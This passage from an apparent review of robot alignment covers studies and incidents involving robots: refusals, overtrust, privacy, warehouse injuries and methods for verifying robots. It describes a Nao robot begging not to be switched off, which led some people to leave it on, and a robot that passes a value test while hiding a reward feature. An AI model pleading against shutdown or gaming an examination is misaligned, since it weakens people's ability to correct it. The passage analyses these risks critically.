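Kuzmenko and Shvai asked people about robots that receive risky orders. Each participant read all ten of the study's scenes, with the robot's response in each scene chosen at random from three options. Participants trusted robots that refused much more than robots that obeyed. They rated refusals that offered an alternative as the safest and refusals that expressed concern as the most empathic.

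The survey did not include a robot that refuses without giving a reason, so it cannot show how much the reasons contributed. It also did not include a robot that asks for clarification, so the benefits of asking in Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation come from their model, not from participants' answers.

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson and colleagues found that people judged a robot less favourably when the force of its refusal did not match the seriousness of the order. A stern rebuke seems excessive if someone asks the robot to peek at a birthday present, while a polite excuse seems too weak if someone asks it to hurt a child. A robot that always refused in the same way would therefore often strike the wrong tone.

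Jackson and Tom Williams also found that a robot's question can change what people consider acceptable. Suppose the owner tells her robot to throw away her housemate's papers, and it asks, "The ones in the folder or the ones on the shelf?" The question implies that the robot is willing to throw the papers away once it knows which ones she means. In experiments published in 2018 and 2019, people who had seen a robot ask this kind of question about a wrongful order judged the action more permissible afterwards.

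A robot designed to ask whenever it is unsure can seem to agree to an unacceptable order just by asking about the details. Many systems check whether an order is clear before they check whether it is acceptable, so they ask this kind of question first. Checking acceptability first would help, and so would better wording. A robot that asks "Are these yours to throw away?" gets the information it needs without suggesting that it has agreed.

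Robots can also influence people by objecting to orders. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz reported in 2014 that people were more likely to drop an order for a small robot to knock over a tower it had built if the robot protested and acted distressed. That influence is welcome when an order is harmful, but these participants had done nothing wrong by asking a robot to knock over a stack of cans.

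### Following a robot, and leaving it switched on

Overtrust undermines the many safety arrangements that rely on a person to notice when a robot is wrong and stop it. A person overtrusts a robot if she underestimates how likely it is to fail or how much harm a failure would do.

In the best-known experiment on this, from 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing them towards an exit they had not used before. All 26 followed its directions instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly.

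Even if a fifth of people would refuse to follow a robot after such a failure, a sample as small as 13 would include no refusers about one time in 18. But the result clearly contradicts the idea that one visible mistake makes most people cautious. In a further test with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture, and only two left the way they had come.

People may also fail to switch a robot off. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people complete tasks with a small humanoid called Nao. The researchers then told each participant that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 participants, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. All 42 people whose robot stayed silent switched it off. Thirteen of the 43 whose robot objected left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as the people with a silent robot. Some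 of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will.

These experiments weaken the assumption that a human overseer will correct a robot's errors, because the participants who failed to step in had what they needed to do so. Robinette's participants knew a way out, and half of them had evidence that the robot was unreliable. Horstmann's participants had a working switch and permission to use it. Failing to step in is the kind of error that makes the switch give little protection in the off-switch game.

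There are good reasons not to generalise too far from these experiments. Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on, and someone whose robot was about to pour boiling water over a child would surely switch it off. Robinette's participants were in an unfamiliar building, under time pressure, with a machine labelled as an emergency guide. An owner knows the way out of her own home and has seen how her robot tends to fail, but months without an accident might make her watch it less closely. Both experiments also predate robots that can hold a conversation, and a robot that can argue may be harder to overrule than one with a few recorded lines.

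As a simple precaution, a robot should not plead to stay on when someone tries to switch it off, although it may need to warn that it is holding something heavy. A maker could unintentionally teach its robots to plead by training them to maximise hours of use, because robots that objected would stay on longer.

It is harder to protect people from mistaken objections that sound reasonable. If a concerned tone and a good explanation persuade people to accept a robot's refusal, they will probably also work when the refusal is based on a factual error. A robot that wrongly classifies its owner's medicine as expired could talk her out of taking it.

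### One rule for other people's cars

A person may also want a correction that a bystander would consider wrong. The best-known evidence comes from self-driving cars, which carry their users among strangers. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of about 1,900 people in the United States.

In one survey of 182 people, 76% judged it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% favoured sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. When another group imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them to save more people.

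It is possible to hold both views without any confusion. Suppose everyone in a town owns a car, and each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having to choose between its passenger and ten random townspeople. A buyer's own yearly risk of dying this way, in millionths, is then:

| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
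| Buyer's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

A buyer is slightly safer in a car that protects its passenger, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, each person's risk is ten in a million instead of one in a million. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore call this choice a social dilemma.

A law requiring all cars to minimise deaths would solve the problem in the table. But in the surveys, people's median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if self-driving cars are much safer overall, a law that puts people off buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. The warning depends on stated intentions from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a car. It also matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers do not buy the car or choose its software.

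In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that a car would seldom face these dilemmas, would have trouble recognising one, and would usually lack the control to act on its choice. A car that can steer precisely enough to choose whom it hits can normally brake instead. Engineers should therefore work on avoiding collisions in general.

Bonnefon and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection in 2019. A car that overtakes a cyclist while a lorry passes on the other side has to choose a position in its lane. Moving towards the cyclist makes the passenger safer and the cyclist less safe. Each choice changes the risk only slightly, but over millions of journeys the software determines how many cyclists and how many passengers die. The researchers compare this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, which protect the car at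 the expense of pedestrians and which European regulators restricted for that reason.

The reply shows convincingly that the question matters, and it applies indoors too. A home robot distributes risk every time it chooses how fast to pass a housemate in the hallway. But the reply also exposes a limit of the surveys, which covered only deaths that were certain to happen. People may feel differently about small changes in risk, such as those from moving a car ten centimetres to the left. An owner who would never agree to injure her housemate might happily choose a faster setting for the robot, even though it makes an injury more likely.

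### What people want kept private

The planning models in Han and colleagues' tests gave privacy a low priority, but prospective buyers seem to care about it when someone describes the risks clearly. In *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) randomly gave 292 people in the United States one of two descriptions of MIMO, a fictional companion robot. In both descriptions, the robot did the same things for its owner. In one, it complied with privacy law and stored its data locally and more securely. In the other, it broke the law, was on by default and ran additional analyses of the user's voice.

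People who read about the invasive version scored 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale of intention to use MIMO, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The true effect may be larger, because the analysis held trust in the robot constant even though people reported their trust after reading the description. If the invasive version lowered their trust, and that made them want MIMO less, the 0.65 does not include that part of the effect.

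The same researchers had earlier surveyed people about robots in general and found no significant link between privacy concerns and intention to use one. Describing a specific robot may have made those concerns concrete enough to affect people's intentions. However, few shops present the risks as plainly as the experiment did. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux also describe interviews about Snackbot, a robot used in a workplace. Most interviewees did not understand what data it collected, which made it hard for them to object. Its humanlike shape also misled some of them about what it could sense, such as whether it could detect objects behind it.

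Even with the privacy-friendly MIMO, participants worried more about what institutions such as the manufacturer would do with their data (an average of 3.14) than about physical privacy (2.02). In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) consider social robots a more serious threat than ordinary smart-home devices because the robots can collect a lot of data, seem humanlike and act on their surroundings.

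The person deciding about MIMO was always the potential user, so none of this measures what the housemate wants. The people a home robot records may worry more about each other than about the manufacturer. *Snitches Get Unplugged* (2024), by Leigh Levinson and others, found that adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots depended on their relationships. A teenager may not mind a robot knowing something as long as it does not tell her parents.

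For *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) held a workshop where six families learned about social robots and discussed how they might use them at home. Parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with a robot collecting and sharing information, depending on the purpose. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It shows that such disagreements exist within families, but a sample of six is too small to show how common they are.

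Encrypting a robot's data or storing it locally would not resolve this kind of conflict, because the robot could still repeat what it heard to someone in the next room. *What should a robot disclose about me?* points out that earlier research on robots and smart homes mostly considered data collection, storage and breaches. Its experiment varied the context in written scenes and found several features that determine what people think is appropriate for a robot to disclose. A single privacy switch would probably be too crude, and a robot might need separate permissions to record something, keep it and tell it to a particular person.

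Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and private homes to identify the concerns that a robot's permissions and rules should cover. Two groups of ethics experts checked the resulting list. Its privacy concerns include robots invading bystanders' privacy without consent, being constantly present in private spaces and building profiles of people. The list also includes less obvious concerns, such as robots reducing contact between people or making their users feel humiliated.

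The list helps designers notice concerns they have overlooked, but it doesn't show which concerns people would rank highest. Experts checked it, and all 43 papers came from authors in North America and Western Europe. Twenty-four of the papers were about healthcare, and only one was mainly about the home. Han and colleagues used the list, together with Li and colleagues' norms, to generate the robot's possible actions in RobotValues, so gaps in this research can carry over into tests of AI models.

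### From a questionnaire to a robot in the kitchen

Written scenes, or vignettes, isolate causes well. Because participants were randomly assigned to read about different versions of MIMO, the difference in intentions must come from the descriptions. Researchers can also use vignettes to ask about fires and fatal crashes that nobody could ethically stage. But participants face no consequences for their answers. In earlier online simulations by Robinette's group, people often stopped following a robot after it made a mistake, whereas everyone followed it in the smoke-filled corridor. The researchers had expected people to be more cautious in the corridor.

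Staged experiments record what people do, so they are better evidence about oversight than surveys. But they are short and involve strangers in a laboratory. A person who refuses to switch off a pleading robot on the first evening may do it readily by the third week, or may have grown fond of the robot. Participants also know that a researcher is responsible for the building and the robot, so they may take the robot's instructions as the researcher's.

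General surveys reach more kinds of people than experiments do and can reveal disagreements that an experiment's designer did not think to include. They provide weaker evidence about causes. For example, Zeng and colleagues found that people who trust cleaning robots accept them more, but accepting the robots might also lead people to trust them.

Such answers predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite a review of 166 studies of online privacy, with more than 75,000 participants. Privacy concerns predicted whether people used online services about as well as whether they intended to, but predicted whether people shared information less well than whether they intended to. If the same is true of robots, a survey may be a fair guide to who will refuse to buy one, but a poorer guide to whether an owner who values privacy will remember to turn off the camera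 when her housemate comes home.

Most of these studies also questioned people one at a time, so they cannot show what a housemate would say with the owner listening. Levinson and colleagues' family workshop is unusual because it brought together people who share a home, although the robot they discussed was still hypothetical.

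## Records from robots in workplaces, homes and public places

Injury logs, leaked pictures and news reports show what robots do outside the laboratory, but they often don't establish what caused a harm. The robot may have malfunctioned, or a person may have steered it badly. It may also have worked as intended and caused harm because someone chose a design or business practice that put people at risk, or because its objective conflicted with the interests of the person it harmed. Harm caused by a malfunction or a careless operator is poor evidence about alignment, much weaker than harm from a robot that worked as intended.

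Many of the deaths on record involve older machines. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary industrial robots, and many occurred during maintenance. The evidence on warehouses is more relevant to alignment because the robots there mostly do what their owners want.

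### Injuries at Amazon's robot sites

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk along the shelves to collect what customers have ordered. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring tall containers of goods to a worker, who stays at one station, takes out the right item and puts it in a bin. This saves the worker a lot of walking and heavy lifting, but the worker repeats the same few movements all day.

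Four comparisons of injuries at warehouses with and without robots reached different results. Engadget reports the findings of Reveal, an investigative newsroom, and OnLabor, a labour law blog, cites those of the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. Retail Brew (2023) gives Amazon's own figures. The academic comparison, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

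| Who compared the sites | Years | Injury rate at robot sites, compared with other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Serious injuries 50% higher |
| Union coalition | 2019 | Serious injuries 54% higher |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe injuries 40% lower, non-severe 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries 15% lower, those causing missed work 18% lower |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Reveal and the unions called an injury serious if the worker missed work or had to move to restricted or lighter duties. Ravindran and colleagues called it severe only if the worker missed work. A strained shoulder that puts someone on light duty is therefore serious in Reveal's figures but non-severe in those of Ravindran and colleagues.

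This could explain the whole difference only if light-duty injuries were more than three times as common as injuries that caused missed work. Otherwise, some of the difference must come from how the buildings differ. Amazon's robots mostly work in warehouses for smaller items, while larger goods go to other sites, so a simple comparison could make robots look safer than they are.

An employer can also change an injury's recorded category from severe to non-severe by offering light duty to someone who would otherwise have stayed at home. Suppose a traditional site has four injuries of each kind per 100 workers. The academic percentages then imply 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries at a robot site. Even if such changes accounted for the entire drop in severe injuries, they would explain only 1.6 of the 3.1 extra non-severe ones.

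### The robot or the quota

Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace at robot sites. Carrier Management (2020), an insurance trade magazine, reports Reveal's finding that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour from workers in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robot sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items. Non-severe injuries rose most around the Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The robots are the same in those weeks, which suggests that the workload matters, although inexperienced temporary staff may also contribute.

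*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes Amazon's internal research on the link between productivity and injuries. The majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote it after interviewing 135 workers. One internal study, which used data from 2017 to 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robot sites, but a weak correlation or none at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness later criticised the study for leaving out other factors, such as how long people had been in the job. If the result is right, the combination of robots and speed explains the injuries better than either does alone.

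Another internal study, Project Elderwand, examined workers who pick items at robot sites. It estimated that, to protect their backs, they should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per working hour. The average was 2,398 per shift, and some sites exceeded 3,000. The team proposed that workstation software stop assigning items to anyone working faster than this limit and show them a break message.

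The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. The study also found that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 picks. At that rate, the limit would reduce injury risk by only about 3% to 4%. A limit might still be worthwhile, but its benefit is much less certain than the 19.1% estimate implies.

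Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says a pilot showed that the forced breaks were ineffective. The committee replies that the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and quotes an Amazon witness who said the software could not enforce the limit. If the software did not slow workers down, the pilot could not show whether slower work would prevent injuries.

Amazon's largest internal study, Project Soteria, examined why injury rates fell by 40% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The company had temporarily stopped disciplining slow workers and allowed more time off, and the study team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. The team asked to keep the changes, but senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity".

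These findings have other possible explanations. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Fear may have made people rush, or some may have slowed down because they were already in pain and reported the injury only after the warning. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury, but some people may have used that time to recover at home without reporting anything.

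Amazon calls the Project Soteria study unsound and says the company never used it. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state threw out the state's citations against Amazon, ruling that regulators had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling weakens the case against the quota but does not establish that the pace is safe.

### Whether reporting explains the difference

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to restricted duties or time off. The committee found that federal or state inspectors had cited at least 20 Amazon sites since 2022 for breaking the recording rules. At a warehouse in New York, Amazon had failed to record 11 such injuries in about six weeks. Amazon describes the problems as small clerical errors.

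Missing records make the true number of injuries uncertain, but they would distort the comparison between robot sites and other sites only if the two groups left out different shares of their injuries. If both left out a third, the ratio of their recorded injuries would be the same as the true ratio.

How far Amazon's injury rate exceeds the average also depends on which warehouses are included. In 2023, Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the average was 4.8 for all American warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon prefers the average for large warehouses because its own have about 1,400 employees on average. The committee objects that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its own injury rate largely determines that average.

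These figures are hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's overall rate of 6.54, all other large warehouses would need a rate of about 0.8 for the average to be 5.4, which is implausible. Either Amazon's large sites are safer than its small ones, or the government survey behind the average does not match the companies' own records.

Amazon's main argument is that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recordable injury rate fell by 28%. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, and compared with 2017 the rate had fallen by only about 10%. Deliveries can also become faster without workers picking faster. Amazon itself credits the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, so the trend does not show whether picking faster injures people.

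This evidence suggests that robots prevent some severe injuries, while the pace expected of people working with them causes many of the minor ones. The size of both effects is uncertain because of weaknesses in reporting. Research from several countries doesn't suggest that robots inevitably injure workers. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites studies that link robots to fewer work injuries in the United States and Germany and fewer compensation claims in South Korea, but to more sick leave in Norwegian manufacturing.

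The warehouse injuries are therefore mainly the result of a business choice. A robot that brings the next container on time is doing its job, and people at Amazon decide how many items the worker should take from it. Items per hour is a proxy objective that does not account for workers' back pain. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what workers at a site achieve in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, but if robots make everyone faster, the expectation rises too. The robots could have made the work easier, but much of the benefit went to the company and its customers as speed.

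### Who sees through a home robot

In 2020, a test version of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum recorded a woman on the toilet. Images from these test robots also showed a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires contract workers to label what is in a picture, and some of those workers, in Venezuela, shared them in private online groups. Eileen Guo obtained 15 of the images and reported the case in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2022.

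iRobot said that it had modified these robots for development and had never sold them to customers. The people testing them were employees or paid participants who had signed agreements, and the robots had bright stickers announcing that they were recording video. In a second article, in January 2023, several testers told Guo that they felt misled. They had not expected people to look at pictures from inside their homes.

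The leak was human misconduct, but iRobot had deliberately recorded real homes so that its vacuums would learn to recognise obstacles. This benefited the company and later customers whose robots got stuck less often. The testers accepted the loss of privacy in return for payment or as part of their jobs. It is less clear what a child in the hallway received or agreed to.

Remote viewing can be part of the service for a home humanoid. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* described trying it. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot during all the chores she saw. The robot took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

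When a 1X home robot cannot yet do a chore alone, it needs a human operator, and these chores are also the most useful for training it. If an operator helps it load a dishwasher, the owner gets the chore done and the company gets a recording that can teach the robot to do it alone next time. A housemate may get nothing from the session, but a stranger still sees his kitchen, even if 1X blurs his face as promised.

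Remote control also makes it harder to judge a robot from what it does. A video of a humanoid folding a shirt may show the operator's skill rather than the robot's. If the robot drops a glass, the cause may be the operator, a slow connection or the robot's balance, and only the company has the records to tell which.

Outsiders can gain access too. In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, as the Australian broadcaster ABC reported later that year. Security researchers had already warned the company about flaws in its products. Leaving those flaws in a machine with a camera and a microphone was a design failure. Sinha and colleagues point out that many models that control robots are too large to run on the robot itself. These robots send their camera images to remote computers, which gives attackers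 another place to intercept them.

### Humanoids at shows

A video that spread online in June 2026 showed a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a young boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff had reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

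The reports suggest an accident, although one online commenter claimed that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing". Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick, and that operators program such moves in advance for shows. Such robots are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. Neither account establishes whether an operator triggered this kick by remote control or the robot was following a fixed sequence.

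In either case, the robot probably did what someone had set it to do, and the failure was letting a child stand within reach. A barrier two metres away would have prevented the injury, whatever the robot's objective was. Omitting the barrier was, broadly, a design or business choice by the organisers. The incident is only weak evidence about the values a robot has learned, because a robot can perform a preset kick without weighing anyone's interests.

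Even basic measurements in such reports can be misleading. Lim gives the force of the kick as about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is roughly the weight of such an object at rest. The force of an impact also depends on the object's speed and how quickly it stops, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the kick was.

Similar accidents had happened earlier in the year. According to Lim, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province in March injured a child with its arm. NDTV describes a school sports day performance in May in which a robot fell over and then began kicking towards the performers. The fall looks like a malfunction, but NDTV's explanation that the number of people "confused" the robot is only a guess.

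In September 2026, another humanoid kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand. Because he controlled the robot with the remote, the video can look like a robot resisting correction. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that nobody was hurt and that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) nevertheless says that the robot seemed to malfunction, and attributes the machine to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

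The demonstration ended with something like a martial-arts bow, so the kicks may have been part of a routine that the engineer was standing too close to. A video cannot show that the robot was resisting control. That would require evidence that its software had represented the remote and selected a movement because it would remove the remote.

### Pavements and road junctions

Delivery robots show more clearly how a robot's task can conflict with other people's needs. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road as the lights changed. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was waiting on the far side, on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. The university had already paused the robot trial when she published her account that November.

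Waiting at the kerb is sensible for a small robot that must not drive into traffic, and the ramp is a natural place to wait because the robot has wheels too. This behaviour can trap someone in the road even if nothing has malfunctioned. If the software scored the robot only on collisions and delivery time, blocking the ramp would not have lowered its score. Starship has not published such a score, so this is only a possible explanation.

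Delivery robots have also collided with people. In September 2025, Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter, posted a video from West Hollywood in which a Serve Robotics delivery robot moved into his path and stopped, and the two collided. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that a Starship robot had hit an Arizona State University employee, who fell and was injured. Such a collision could result from poor detection, a slow response or an unsuitable rule for passing people, and each cause would need a different remedy.

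The best-documented conflict between a vehicle's passenger and other people concerns a feature that Tesla introduced in 2020. It let the company's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Drivers could select a profile named "Assertive", which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. Tesla allowed a rolling stop only if, among other conditions, the car had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

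The car's occupants saved a few seconds at each junction. Anyone the cameras missed bore most of the risk, without having chosen the profile. In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles to disable the feature after discussions with American regulators. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. The case therefore shows that the passenger was deliberately favoured, but does not show how much harm this did.

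Bonnefon and colleagues used a car overtaking a cyclist to illustrate small shifts in risk. The rolling stop is a real example of such a shift, except that the driver chose the setting.

### Counting robots and the harm they do

It is hard to say how common any of these events are. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for floor cleaning and other household jobs. There are far fewer humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, while its competitor IDC estimated about 18,000. If shipments have kept growing, tens of thousands of humanoids are probably in use by late 2026, but many are in laboratories, factories and shows.

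Companies publish their own fleet figures. Amazon reported more than 750,000 mobile robots in its warehouses, and announced its millionth robot in July 2025. Starship had more than 2,700 delivery robots by late 2025, and Serve Robotics had about 2,000. These totals include both robots that work twelve hours a day and robots waiting for repair, so they are a poor measure of how often people encounter a robot.

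A useful accident rate divides the number of accidents by hours of operation, journeys or encounters. Suppose dancing humanoids injured two children in a year. That would be one injury per 2,500 performances if they gave 5,000 that year, or one per 25,000 if they gave 50,000. Videos of the injuries would look the same in both cases, and nobody publishes the number of performances.

Authorities also count incidents differently depending on the type of robot. American employers log work injuries but usually don't have to record whether a robot set the pace of work. Since 2021, US road regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates national totals for injuries at home from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The United States has no comparable national system that routinely counts how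 often delivery robots block a pavement.

News coverage also favors spectacular events, so collections of news reports underrepresent small, repeated ones. A kick from a robot in a clown wig attracts millions of viewers, while a wheelchair user delayed for half a minute by a delivery robot may tell nobody. News reports are still good evidence that a type of event can happen, and a single well-documented case can be enough to justify changing where a robot waits.

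The companies involved often hold the best evidence about the cause of an incident, and they have reasons to present it favourably. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Without the full video, the case would have looked like an unavoidable collision caused by someone else. The dragging showed a serious fault in the robotaxi's own response, because it should not have tried to clear the road with a person underneath.

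Workers, unions and politicians also have interests that may affect what they say. The 135 people who spoke to the Senate committee chose to do so, and Amazon notes that it employs more than 800,000 people in the United States. The 135 accounts can show how a quota operates, but not what share of workers it injures.

Harm from recordings is the hardest to count. An unwanted picture causes no physical injury, so it does not appear in injury logs, and the person in it may never find out. The Roomba images became public only because contract workers had shared them and a journalist obtained copies.

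## Verification, standards and law for robots

Accident records reveal problems only after people have been harmed. Before a robot enters a home, its maker or an outside examiner can question it about its values, prove that it will stay within a physical limit, inspect the model that controls it, or run trials and count the failures. These checks rely on different assumptions, and a robot could pass all of them and still serve its owner at a housemate's expense.

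### A short examination in values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that a person could put to any robot. The test does not try to recover the robot's whole reward function. It only checks whether the behaviour that is best by the robot's reward is also best, or nearly best, by the person's. In symbols, a robot is aligned to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if, from every starting situation $s$,

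$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{robot}}(s) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most that anyone could achieve by the person's standards, and $V^{\text{robot}}(s)$ is what the robot's behaviour achieves by the same standards.

The exact version of the test assumes that the person and the robot both score situations by a weighted sum of the same features, and that the robot always maximises its own sum. In each question, the robot chooses between two courses of action, and each right answer rules out some sets of weights. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward adds $w_p$ for each plate cleared and subtracts $w_m$ for each minute spent and $w_d$ for destroying the housemate's documents. If the robot would spend two minutes to clear one more plate, then $w_p > 2w_m$. If it would leave two plates uncleared to save the documents, then $w_d > 2w_p$. Together, these imply $w_d > 4w_m$, so the examiner does not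 need to ask whether the robot would make a four-minute detour around the documents.

Leaving out redundant questions keeps a verification test short. In a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering the water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions.

The two kitchen answers do not show what the robot would do if the detour took six minutes. A robot with weights of 1 for a minute, 2.1 for a plate and 4.3 for the documents would pass the test but destroy the documents to avoid that detour. The examiner would have to add a question for any home where such a detour could arise. Brown and colleagues also prove that a test with only two queries can cover an unlimited family of environments. But the examiner must be able to construct any environment and determine everything the robot would do in it, which is far from possible with a real robot.

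Researchers used a driving simulator to generate tests from a simulated person's choices between pairs of manoeuvres. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 choices. In a pilot, a test based on real people's choices was 72% accurate. This is a useful first result, but a test that misjudges more than one robot in four is too inaccurate to license robots responsibly.

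An examiner who can only watch a robot's actions cannot verify its alignment exactly, because the robot may act differently next time. A VLA trained to copy demonstrations may also have no reward function to examine. An examiner could ask the planning model to rank two actions, but, as Sinha and colleagues warn, a robot's reasoning and actions can disagree.

For bystanders, the most important assumption is that the robot and the examiner share the same list of features. If the robot's reward includes a bonus for recorded video and the examiner has no such feature, the robot can pass with a perfect score. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can detect missing features, as in Bobu and others' work on physical corrections, but this helps only if someone gives feedback that involves the missing feature.

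The test also uses one person's values as the standard. In the earlier recording example, the robot would have to film everywhere to pass the owner's test and nowhere to pass the housemate's. No robot can pass both, and the method provides no basis for choosing whose test to use.

### Proving that a limit holds

A formal proof starts from a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and shows that no sequence of events allowed by the model breaks a stated limit. Unlike trials, it covers every case in the model, including cases nobody has thought of.

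Suppose the limit is that the robot must have stopped before it touches anyone. The robot moves at speed $v$, takes $\tau$ seconds to react and then slows at a rate $b$, while a person walks towards it at up to $h$ metres per second. The robot must start to react when the person is at least this far away:

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + h\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right)$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers, and the last is the distance the person covers in the same time. With $v = 1$, $\tau = 0.2$, $b = 2$ and $h = 1.6$, the distance is 1.57 metres. A robot that always reacts at that distance is provably safe for anyone who walks at 1.6 metres per second or less.

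A child may run at 3 metres per second, which raises the required distance to 2.55 metres. A robot that reacted at 1.57 metres would still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it hit the child. At the original walking speed, a slippery floor that halved the robot's braking rate would raise the required distance to 2.62 metres. In both cases the proof would still be mathematically valid, but its model would no longer match the room. The proof also depends on the robot detecting the child.

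Even the choice of limit can favour one party. In 2013, Stefan Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish guarantees for ground robots that avoid moving obstacles. One guarantee was that the robot would never be moving when a collision occurred. A robot that meets only this guarantee is still "provably safe", but it may stop directly in the path of someone who has no time to stop. A stricter guarantee made the robot responsible for giving way by also requiring it to leave the other party enough room to brake.

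Control barrier functions allow similar proofs for a moving robot arm. For values, the main obstacle is stating what to prove, because no one has agreed on a formula for respecting a housemate's privacy.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers have only recently applied it to vision-language-action models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that relatively little such work existed in robotics.

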